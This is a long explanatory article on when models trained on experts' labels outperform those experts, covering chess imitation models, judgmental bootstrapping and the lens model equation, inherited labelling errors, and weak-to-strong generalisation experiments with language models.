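The first two models became better than every player whose games they had learned from, but only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The ratings are uncertain by tens of points because the researchers first had to estimate Stockfish's rating on Lichess, but the gains of about 200 and 450 points or more are much larger.

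Much of the improvement came from a few positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated probability of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is consistent with weak players making reasonable moves for much of the game and then blundering. If different players blunder in different ways, the reasonable move is still the most common choice.

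Zhang and colleagues think that the third model failed because its training games were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, so removing those mistakes would leave a player rated 1500. But a player rated 1500 doesn't seem to play like one rated 2000 who makes extra random mistakes. Players at that level may share the same gaps in their understanding, which a vote among them can't correct.

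To test this, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times. As they expected, variety was lowest in the games of players rated up to 1500 and highest in those of players rated up to 1000. The evidence is limited because nearly every position in the middle of a game is unique, so the comparison had to leave those positions out. Moves can also vary because several are equally good. None of the three models got much beyond 1500, which may be about as well as a network of this size can play without the board as input. Training the same network on stronger players' games would help to separate these explanations.

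Later chess results show that a model can also fall well short of the people it imitates. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer model that also learned only by prediction, without rewards or search. It scored 89 per cent in 200 games against the Zhang group's model trained on players rated up to 1500, equivalent to a lead of about 363 rating points. Prediction alone can therefore produce a stronger player than the earlier models, but the match doesn't show how much of the lead came from better training games and how much from a better network.

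The researchers then trained 14 versions of the model further, each on the games of one player (ten current top players and four historical ones). The versions' playing strength stayed within 40 points of the original model's, which was about 1886 in one test. Their accuracy in predicting the chosen player's moves in new games changed by −0.5 to +3.2 percentage points. Only 1,000 to 10,000 games were available for each player. Averaging removes a player's random mistakes, but it doesn't supply the calculation that led to the good moves. In the terms used for wheat, the model's own error m was too large for cleaner training data to help much.

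### Other ways to outperform the experts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways an imitating model can beat its experts, and call one of them, the removal of scattered mistakes, "skill denoising". To study them, they built an artificial world of facts about invented people and places, then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The researchers trained language models on short texts written by these experts.

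In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent. Choosing the most probable answer works like taking a vote among the experts, and the vote was unusually effective here because their false beliefs were independent of one another.

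"Skill selection" works even when many people share the same false belief, provided those who know a subject write about it more than those who don't. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 30 per cent of chemical ones, and a chemist does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each is right 60 per cent of the time. If both answer every question, a model that draws answers at random from their mixture is also right 60 per cent of the time. But if each writes 90 per cent of the answers in their own field, its accuracy is

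0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

It is more accurate than both experts, even without lowering the temperature. This doesn't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. In the artificial world, models came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. Doctors who label whatever image comes next don't choose the subjects they know best, so a hospital would have to match them by sending difficult scans to the right specialists.

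In "skill generalisation", the model answers questions that none of the experts could. One expert might know which town a singer comes from, and another which river flows through that town. A model that has learned both facts could name the river in the singer's home town. Abreu and colleagues trained a larger language model on such pairs of facts where one expert knew both, then tested it on pairs that no single expert knew. It got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. Accuracy rose above 60 per cent when the model first wrote out the intermediate fact, such as the town. Each step then needed only a fact that some expert knew, so the problem became one of selection again. The experts in this test had no false beliefs, so the test doesn't show how well a model combines facts from unreliable sources.

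All these methods depend on what the experts already know. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not, and Abreu and colleagues exclude the discovery of new skills from their scheme.

To go further, a model needs information about which actions succeed. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines demonstrations by imperfect experts with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The learner starts from the demonstrations and departs from them where other actions earn higher rewards. Imperfect demonstrations are easier to collect, since nobody has to check that the experts acted optimally.

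Another approach, which Zhang and colleagues mention, is the Decision Transformer. It learns from records of actions and the score each sequence of actions achieved. Its user can request a higher score than any in the training data, and sometimes the model achieves it. In both approaches the scores are a criterion independent of the experts, so the model is no longer learning only from them. The chess program AlphaZero used no human games. It learned from the results of games against itself and became far stronger than the version of Stockfish available at the time.

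## Do statistical models of experts' judgements beat the experts?

The chess models learned from thousands of players. Psychologists have studied a simpler case since the 1960s, in which a model imitates a single expert. A researcher asks a clinician to judge several hundred patients from a fixed list of test scores, then fits a linear equation that predicts the clinician's judgements from those scores. The equation then judges patients in the clinician's place. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, because experts seem to pull themselves up by their own bootstraps. (In statistics, "bootstrapping" is an unrelated method of resampling data.)

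*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) explained why an equation fitted to a clinician's judgements might be more accurate than the clinician, even though it is fitted without the patients' true diagnoses. Boredom, fatigue and distraction make a clinician judge the same scores differently on different days, and this variation can only reduce accuracy. The equation always gives the same answer for the same scores, and fitting it to many judgements averages out most of the variation. But the equation also loses any valid knowledge that a weighted sum of the scores can't express.

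To find out which effect is larger, researchers compare the expert and the equation with an independent criterion. They usually measure the correlation with the criterion, which they call validity. It is 1 if the judgements rise and fall exactly in line with the criterion and 0 if there is no linear relation. Constant bias doesn't affect validity, so it would stay the same if a clinician rated every patient two points higher. These studies therefore show how well experts and models tell cases apart, which is only part of accuracy.

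### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg used judgements that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. All the patients had been diagnosed with either clear psychosis or clear neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists studied each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate linear equation to each psychologist's ratings, with one weight for each of 11 MMPI scores. The task looked hard for linear equations because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores.

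| | Validity of the clinician | Validity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| All 29 clinicians' ratings averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model of the clinician's judgements was more accurate than the clinician, although the average gain was only 0.03. Even the best linear equation, fitted to the actual diagnoses instead of a clinician's judgements, had a validity of only 0.46.

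When Goldberg fitted the models to 86 of the profiles and tested them on the other 775, they still beat the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons. The models did worse when fitted to fewer profiles. At the clinic where the psychologists did best, all 29 models beat them when Goldberg used all 200 profiles for both fitting and testing, with an average gain of 0.05. When he used only 33 profiles for fitting, 62 per cent of the models beat the psychologists on the remaining profiles, and the average gain fell to 0.01. One would expect this from the regression formula, since 33 judgements are few for estimating 11 weights.

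A weakness of the study is that some of the diagnoses it used as its criterion may not have been independent of the test scores. Goldberg marks only three of the seven patient groups as "uncontaminated", which in research on tests usually means that whoever made the diagnosis hadn't seen the test results. In those three groups, the average model's advantage was 0.02, 0.10 and −0.07, and the clinicians did better in the largest group, which had 181 of the 300 patients. The models' overall lead therefore came mostly from the other four groups.

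An earlier experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Goldberg describes, doesn't have this problem because the experimenters set the correct answers themselves. They trained people to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour, using a rule in which the effect of one feature depended on the others. One person's answers had a validity of 0.84, and a linear model of those answers had a validity of 0.89, even though the true rule wasn't linear.

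When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 clinicians, modelling the average did not improve accuracy. Averaging had already removed most of the clinicians' individual variation, so the model had little left to remove and lost some valid information. The averaged ratings were also more accurate than the average single clinician's model (0.35 against 0.31). A clinic that wants accuracy and can afford it should therefore ask many clinicians about each patient. A model is much cheaper, because the clinicians can stop once they have judged enough cases to fit it. The best clinician's model was more accurate than the averaged ratings, but choosing it requires knowing who the best clinician is. Goldberg found that neither consistency nor agreement with the group reliably identified the best clinician.

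### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgement to looking at the world through a lens made of cues, the pieces of information available to the judge. In 1964 Hammond, Hursch and Todd expressed this idea as an equation, which Tucker rewrote in the form that researchers now use. It uses two linear models based on the same cues, one to predict the criterion and one to predict the expert's judgements.

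| Symbol | Meaning | Average in Goldberg's study |
|---|---|---|
| Re | Correlation between the criterion and the equation that predicts it | 0.46 |
| Rs | Correlation between the expert's judgements and the equation that predicts them | 0.77 |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two equations | 0.68 |
| C | Correlation between the parts of the criterion and of the judgements that the equations leave unexplained | 0.08 |

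Re measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues, and G measures how closely the expert's weights match the best ones. Researchers often call Rs consistency, which is slightly misleading because an expert who always applied the same non-linear rule would be perfectly consistent and still have an Rs below 1.

To derive the equation, put every quantity on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1. Let P be the prediction of the criterion from the cues and Q the prediction of the expert's judgements. Let U and V be the parts that these predictions leave unexplained. Then

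criterion = Re·P + √(1−Re²)·U

judgement = Rs·Q + √(1−Rs²)·V

The expert's validity is the average product of the two lines. P and Q have a correlation of G, and U and V have a correlation of C. The other two products average to zero, because what a least-squares equation leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with every cue, and so with any weighted sum of the cues. This gives

expert's validity = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

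The model of the expert simply reports Q. Its validity is the average product of Q and the criterion, which is G·Re.

Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.6 and Rs is 0.8. The model's validity is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The expert's is 0.54 × 0.8 + C × 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.432 + 0.48C. This is about 0.48 if C is 0.1, which is lower than the model's validity, and about 0.58 if C is 0.3, which is higher. In both cases the expert's departures from the equation reduce the first term by 0.108, so the expert beats the model only if those departures carry enough valid information to make up for this.

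In general, the model wins when

C < [G·Re/√(1−Re²)] × √[(1−Rs)/(1+Rs)]

which in the example means when C is below 0.225. If Rs were 0.95 instead of 0.8, the limit would drop to about 0.11. An expert who rarely departs from the equation can therefore beat it with departures that are only slightly informative, but the margin will be tiny because the two nearly always agree.

In 1981 Colin Camerer used this equation to set out general conditions under which bootstrapping succeeds, and he concluded from his review that it works well for many kinds of task. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of results. The model's advantage was greater when the criterion was more predictable, when judges were less consistent and when C was smaller.

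The design of some experiments determines the result in advance. Experimenters often create the criterion by adding random noise to a weighted sum of the cues. Nobody can predict the noise, so C is zero apart from chance, and by the equation the model must be more accurate than the people if G is positive and Rs is below 1. Such an experiment can measure how inconsistent people are, but it can't show whether their departures from a linear rule contain useful knowledge.

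### Graduate admissions and later reviews

In 1971, Robyn Dawes fitted a model to a graduate school admissions committee's judgements of 111 students. According to his later paper, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, the criterion was the faculty's ratings of the students. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists four cues for the study and gives the model's validity as 0.06 higher than the committee's. Even a single cue, such as undergraduate grades, predicted success better than the committee.

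The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the committee, because the faculty could only rate students who had been admitted. If the committee admitted the applicants it rated highest, its ratings of those students would fall in a narrow range, which would lower their correlation with the faculty's ratings. The model's predictions would be more spread out, since the committee hadn't used them to choose anyone. The criterion was also subjective, since a professor's rating of a student is closer to a small panel's verdict than to an objective fact.

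Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks, with an average of 19 judges each. The mean validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for their models. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks.) The results differ greatly between kinds of judge.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average advantage of the model | Average C |
|---|---|---|---|
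| Novice judges | 200 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Judges with some training | 29 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Expert judges | 27 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Researcher supplied the cues | 211 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Judges had to work out the cues | 40 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Most of the evidence for bootstrapping comes from novices in laboratories, and the models' average advantage almost disappears for experts. The lens equation suggests that this is because experts' departures from the model contain useful information, which offsets much of the harm from their inconsistency. With the experts' average figures (G = 0.68, Re = 0.74, Rs = 0.83 and C = 0.17), inconsistency lowers their validity by about 0.09, and the information in their departures raises it by about 0.06. These amounts are approximate because the equation holds exactly for each judge but not for averages. Karelaia and Hogarth also point out that a proper test needs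 new cases, whereas their figures for the models come from the same cases the models were fitted to.

Kaufmann and Wittmann included only tasks that resembled real decisions, and left out any in which judges received feedback. Across 52 tasks with 532 experts and 578 novices, the model's average advantage was 0.07. It was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). In their list of results, the model was ahead in 35 tasks, behind in 11 and level to two decimal places in 6.

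Kaufmann and Wittmann then corrected the figures for measurement error, using 31 of the studies. This raised the average advantage to 0.23, and experts now appeared to gain slightly more from bootstrapping than novices did. But the two analyses used different sets of studies, and Kaufmann and Wittmann caution against comparing them directly. Few studies in their collection gave experts and novices the same tasks. In one that did, both groups forecast temperature and rain, and the models had no advantage.

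### When the expert knows something the model doesn't

An admissions tutor who knows that an applicant's grades fell during a term in hospital should depart from an equation that uses only grades and test scores, because the equation can't allow for this. But *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports that lens model studies have found very little valid knowledge of the kind that supporters of expert assessment attribute to psychologists who assess job candidates. These supporters say that the psychologists notice revealing behaviour, test their hunches during an interview and see how the information fits together.

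That reply is weaker than it looks, because most of those studies gave judges only the cues that the model used, so C could rise above zero only if judges used the cues non-linearly. Where judges had to work out the cues for themselves, the average C was 0.13. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that these judges were using information that the models left out.

Judges sometimes clearly outperformed their models. In a study by Grebstein that Kaufmann and Wittmann include, clinicians and students estimated people's IQs from summaries of their responses to inkblots. The two groups of clinicians did better than their models by 0.14 and 0.17, and the students by 0.19. Since the students outperformed their models by at least as much as the clinicians did, the linear models probably missed something that people could see without clinical experience. The study used only 30 profiles with ten cues each,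 so these figures are rough.

An organisation doesn't have to choose between the expert and the model, at least if it has some outcome data. In the worked example with C = 0.3, the expert's departures from the model have a validity of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 on their own. They are uncorrelated with the model's predictions, so the best weighted sum of the two has a validity of

√(0.54² + 0.24²) = 0.59

This is slightly better than the expert's 0.58, because the combination gives the departures less weight than the expert does. If C is only 0.1, the best combination scores 0.55, barely more than the model alone.

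With enough outcome data, the organisation could do better still by fitting the equation to the outcomes instead of the judgements. The equation's validity would then be Re, or 0.6. If C is 0.3, adding the expert's departures as another cue would raise it to √(0.6² + 0.24²) = 0.65. Goldberg recommended fitting to outcomes wherever they are available, and proposed bootstrapping for cases such as a suicide prevention centre, where staff seldom find out reliably what happened to their callers.

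### Do the expert's own weights matter?

A model of an expert's judgements can beat the expert without containing much of the expert's insight, because linear models with random weights can beat experts too. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) compared real judges with linear equations whose weights he had chosen at random. In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan reported on five judgement tasks. According to Yu and Kuncel, random positive weights, kept the same for every case, did as well as the human judges or better on average.

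Weighted sums of related cues tend to be similar even when the weights differ. Suppose an admissions committee uses three cues on the same scale, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. One member weights them 3, 2 and 1, and another weights them 1, 2 and 3. The members disagree about which cue matters most, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.92. Equal weights would produce scores that have a correlation of 0.98 with either member's. But if the first member mistakenly gave the most important cue a weight of −3 instead of 3, the resulting scores would have a correlation of −0.15 with the correct ones.

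An expert can therefore have a G of 0.92 while ranking the cues in reverse order of importance. The equation mainly needs a list of relevant cues and the direction in which each one points. In a random-weight model, the researcher supplies both by choosing the cues and making the weights positive. The "random" model therefore includes some expert knowledge, though it may be knowledge that many non-experts share, such as that good grades are better than bad ones.

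Yu and Kuncel extended the comparison to hiring, using records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, in three samples. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates, who received ratings on seven qualities such as communication and leadership. The psychologists then combined these into one overall rating. The criterion was the candidates' later performance, as rated by their supervisors. Yu and Kuncel drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5, applied them to all the candidates in a sample and calculated the validity of the resulting scores. They repeated this 10,000 times. In a second simulation, they drew new weights for every candidate, so the scores followed no consistent policy.

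In two of the samples, the psychologists' validity fell within the range for random weights that were redrawn for each candidate. In the third, it was at the low end of the range for random weights that stayed the same for all candidates. Yu and Kuncel conclude that consistent random weights reliably outperformed the experts. If the psychologists were adjusting their weights to suit each candidate, the adjustments seem to have helped little.

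However, the study tests only the last step of the psychologists' work, which was combining the seven ratings. Someone who had never met the candidates could have done that step, but the ratings themselves depended on interviews, group discussions and other exercises. The random equations used all of that information through the ratings. The supervisors' ratings were also opinions, and supervisors may have valued qualities other than good management.

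*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites Goldberg's result as an early example of a model that learned from experts and outperformed them. Modern image models resemble his equations in this respect, but the finding about random weights doesn't apply to them. A network that reads scans takes millions of pixel values as input, and nobody can say in advance whether a brighter pixel should count for or against disease. It has to learn from the experts' labels which features matter and in which direction, so it depends on the experts' knowledge much more than Goldberg's equations did.

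## Which of the experts' errors does a model inherit?

A network trained on experts' labels to read scans learns some of the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge of disease. It inherits in full any bias that is the same for every case, while random slips mostly average out. Many other errors are more common in certain types of case, and whether the model inherits them depends mainly on whether its input shows which cases are affected.

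### Errors that the input predicts

Write the label for a case with input x as

y = t(x) + b(x) + e

where t(x) is the true value, b(x) is the average error that experts make on cases with that input, and e is the rest of the error, which averages to zero for every x. This is the equation used for wheat, except that b can now differ from case to case. The part b(x) is the learnable error. (For simplicity, the equation assumes that the input determines the true value. If it doesn't, the model also has an error of its own, like m in the wheat example.)

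Least-squares fitting looks for the output m that makes the average of (y − m)² as small as possible. If ȳ is the average label for a given input, then

average of (y − m)² = average of (y − ȳ)² + (ȳ − m)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on m, so the best output is ȳ, which equals t(x) + b(x). A flexible model with enough labels therefore removes e and keeps all of b(x). If s² is the variance of e, the mean squared errors over all cases are

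model: average of b(x)²

one label: average of b(x)² + s²

so under these conditions the model can't be less accurate on average than a single label.

For example, suppose radiologists measure smooth tumours correctly on average but make ragged ones 2 mm too large. Half of the tumours are ragged, and the random error in each reading has a standard deviation of 3 mm. The model's mean squared error is 0.5 × 4 = 2 mm², compared with 2 + 9 = 11 mm² for a single reading. The model is much more accurate, but it still overestimates every ragged tumour by 2 mm, and more labels from the same radiologists won't correct this.

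Whether a model can learn a mistake depends on its inputs. Suppose instead that the radiologists read 10 per cent of scans at night and measure those tumours 2 mm too large. A model given only the image can't distinguish these scans from the others, so it adds the average error of 0.2 mm to every tumour, for a mean squared error of 0.04 mm². If the image file also contains the time of the reading, the model can learn to add 2 mm at night, and its mean squared error rises to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 mm². The model does worse with the time of the reading because the time predicts the radiologists' mistakes and not the size of the tumour.

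A model can also fail to inherit an error because it is too simple to reproduce it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that under squared error a linear learner inherits only the part of the labels' error that it can represent. The accuracy of the labels alone therefore doesn't determine how accurate the model will be. In one of their examples, labels with a mean squared error of 5 produce a model with an error of either 3 or 6. These figures would result if the model had an error of 2 even with perfect labels, and the labels' error had two parts, of 4 and 1, only one of which the model could represent. Its error would be 2 + 1 = 3 if it could represent the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it could represent the larger.

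In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested the distinction between learnable and random errors. They used a language model to turn science questions with proposed answers into lists of numerical features. One classifier, the supervisor, learned from correct labels but could use only some of the features. It then labelled about 13,000 new questions, and a second classifier, the student, learned from those labels using all the features. Since the student had every feature the supervisor used, it could reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes, and it was little more accurate than the supervisor.

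The researchers then randomly flipped just enough of the correct labels to make the set exactly as accurate as the supervisor's labels. A student trained on this set was substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third test, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student learned the supervisor's learnable errors but not the random ones, so its accuracy was close to what the supervisor's had been before they added the random errors.

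### How choosing the majority label amplifies mistakes

When the labels are categories, a model can be less accurate than a single expert even with unlimited data. It learns the most common label for each kind of input, so it avoids the errors experts make occasionally but always repeats the ones they usually make, where a single expert would sometimes be right.

Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and experts are right on 90 per cent of easy cases and 30 per cent of hard ones. Also suppose the model can distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

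| Easy cases (%) | Hard cases (%) | Experts' accuracy (%) | Model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 | 80 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 | 70 |

The model is 10 points more accurate than the experts on easy cases and 30 points less accurate on hard ones, so it is more accurate overall only if more than three quarters of the cases are easy.

Even in the first row, where the model is more accurate overall, it gets every hard case wrong, while a single expert gets 30 per cent of them right. If the hard cases are patients with a rare form of a disease, three in ten would get the right diagnosis from the first doctor, and some of the others might get it from a second. The model would misdiagnose all of them, and running it again would not change that.

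A model can become less accurate than the experts when it turns a probability into a definite answer. Suppose experts use 1 for "disease" and 0 for "no disease", and their labels average 0.3 for a hard patient who has the disease. Then 70 per cent of the labels are wrong by 1, so their mean squared error is 0.7. A model that reports 0.3 has a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49, and reporting the average always gives a lower error like this when experts disagree. Rounding 0.3 down to "no disease" raises the model's error to 1.

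A hospital could keep the 0.3 and send such patients for more tests. But the model would also report 0.3 for healthy patients whom 30 per cent of experts wrongly diagnose with the disease. The hospital can tell from the 0.3 that experts disagree about such patients, but not which experts are right.

### Experts who make the same mistakes

Asking several experts about each training case seems an obvious remedy, and it works to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose n experts each have an error with variance s², and each pair of errors has a correlation of r. As with related laboratory errors, the variance of their average is

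s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

which never falls below rs². The panel is worth n/[1 + (n − 1)r] independent experts, which approaches 1/r as the panel grows. At a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. At 0.5, no panel is worth more than two.

Correlated errors also limit the accuracy of majority votes. If voters are independent and each is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of a large enough committee is almost never wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives the limit for correlated voters, using correlations measured between language models from different families. Even an infinitely large committee would have 21 to 90 per cent of a single voter's error rate, so with voters who are right 80 per cent of the time, it would be wrong about 4 to 18 per cent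 of the time. The same calculation works for people, although their correlations may be different.

Letting the experts talk to each other doesn't necessarily reduce their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research, which found that social influence makes people's estimates converge without making them more accurate.

A panel averages several experts' judgements of the same case, whereas a model averages over similar cases, so they remove different errors. Suppose the referral letters for 10 per cent of patients with a benign lump wrongly mention an earlier cancer, and every radiologist who reads such a letter reports "malignant". A panel of any size would misdiagnose those patients. A model given only the scans would classify all the lumps correctly, because 90 per cent of similar lumps are labelled "benign".

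| Cause of the mistake | Large panel of experts | Model trained on many cases |
|---|---|---|
| One expert's momentary slip | Removes it | Removes it |
| One expert's habit on a visible type of case | Removes it | Removes it if enough other experts also labelled such cases |
| Something that misleads every expert but is not in the model's input | Keeps it | Removes it if such cases are a minority among those that look alike |
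| Something in the model's input that misleads every expert | Keeps it | Keeps it |

The third row has a cost, because most referral letters are accurate and a model that can't read them loses useful information.

### Can the labels reveal their own errors?

Statisticians have methods for estimating each expert's reliability from the labels alone. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) give each annotator a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each label for each true class. They fit these tables together with an image classifier. Many combinations of tables and classifier fit the labels equally well, since a doubtful "7" might be the annotator's mistake or a badly written digit. They choose the combination in which the annotators are as unreliable as the data allow. They prove that this recovers the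 correct tables under certain conditions, and in their experiments it worked even with one label per image.

The conditions do not hold for the errors that matter most here. Tanno and colleagues assume that annotators make mistakes independently of one another, and that the chance of a mistake depends only on the image's true class. If every grader mistakes dust on the lens for disease, both assumptions fail, and the method will tend to treat the mistaken label as correct.

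An error that all the supervisors share doesn't show up in their disagreements, which reflect only the differences between their errors. A better method wouldn't solve this without more information, just as the wheat laboratory couldn't detect a constant bias from its own data.

The shared error also affects how much weight a model should give to each supervisor. In an example by Li and Cai, each of two supervisors gives the same labels in both of two possible worlds, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which world is the real one, but a few correct labels can. With m supervisors, choosing the weights requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however large the student model is.

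### Knowledge from elsewhere

Correct labels are one kind of outside information. Another is relevant knowledge that a model might start with, such as a physical law an engineer built into it or patterns it learned from other data. This knowledge can offset a learnable error, as a simple calculation shows.

Return to the ragged tumours that radiologists measure 2 mm too large. Suppose the model's earlier knowledge would make it measure them 1 mm too small, and that this knowledge counts as much in the fit as 100 labels. After n labels from the radiologists, the model's output is a weighted average of the two, with an average error of

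(2n − 100)/(n + 100) mm

| Labels for ragged tumours | Model's average error (mm) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 |
| 50 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 |
| 10,000 | 1.97 |

With 50 labels the errors cancel, and the model is more accurate than either the radiologists or its earlier knowledge. With 10,000 labels it has nearly all of the radiologists' error. More labels of the same kind can therefore make a model worse, which never happens when the errors are purely random. The cancellation also depends on the two sources making different mistakes. If estimates from the earlier knowledge had been 1 mm too large, the model would have been more accurate than the radiologists but never more accurate than that knowledge alone.

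### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect in large language models in December 2023. They were concerned that people might one day have to train AI systems on tasks that the systems can do better than their trainers. Since no such systems were available, they used a small model in place of the human expert.

First they fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task, which means that they trained it further after its general training on text. This was the weak supervisor. It labelled new examples, and the researchers fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on its labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. They called the result weak-to-strong generalisation when the student was more accurate than its supervisor, and measured it by the share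 of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor)/(larger model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

A share of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a share of 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

In a small experiment with photographs, for example, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that classified 56.6 per cent of the test images correctly. The student used a stronger network that had learned from images without category labels. It got 64.2 per cent right when trained on AlexNet's answers and 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's answers therefore recovered (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or about 42 per cent, of the gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels.

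The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering science questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some pairs closer in size |
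| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but seldom did almost as well as when trained on correct labels. In chess, when the supervisor stayed the same, larger students closed a smaller share of the gap between its performance and theirs with correct labels. Burns and colleagues got better results there by using models of intermediate size, each of which labelled examples for the next larger one. An extra model adds errors, much as an extra comparison adds uncertainty in a chain of weights, but it also brings knowledge of its own that can more than offset those errors.

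On the language tasks, a change to the training target helped much more. The researchers mixed the supervisor's label with the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's answer (0 or 1)

They called this an auxiliary confidence loss and raised α to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor gives a 30 per cent probability of "yes" and the student's answer is "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training now pushes the student towards "yes". For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The loss helped little or not at all when the two models were close in size. It also used information that doesn't come from individual labels, namely that each task had about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers.

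### How much the students copied

A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right. If the supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, the student must be copying mistakes in at least 10 per cent of cases. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

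Burns and colleagues expected that a student trained on unlimited data would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before training had covered every example once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the share of the gap recovered by 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding that peak required the correct labels.

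They also made imitation trivially easy by adding a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's answer. This made all the supervisor's errors predictable from the input. The average share recovered fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent, with an uncertainty of more than 10 points. The supervisor's labels had not changed, so the falls came entirely from adding its answers to the questions.

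### Later theory

Theorists have since identified several reasons why a student may fail to learn its supervisor's errors. One is that the student can't represent them. If the student can represent the truth exactly, has unlimited data and fits by squared error within a linear class, its gain over the supervisor equals the average squared difference between their answers, a result that Li and Cai credit to Charikar and colleagues. Suppose the labels have a mean squared error of 5, of which the student filters out 4. The student's error is then 1, so its gain is 4, which is also its mean squared difference from the labels. Anyone could measure this gain without correct labels, but only by assuming that the student can represent the truth. If the student would have an error of 2 even when trained on perfect labels, as in the earlier example, the gain is 2 instead of 4, and it may be impossible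 to tell this from the unlabelled data.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) link the expected gain to the same kind of difference under weaker assumptions. They find that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher when it approximates the teacher's posterior mean, a kind of average over possible teachers. Taking this average is like averaging many readings by one radiologist, except that the variation comes from how the teacher was trained.

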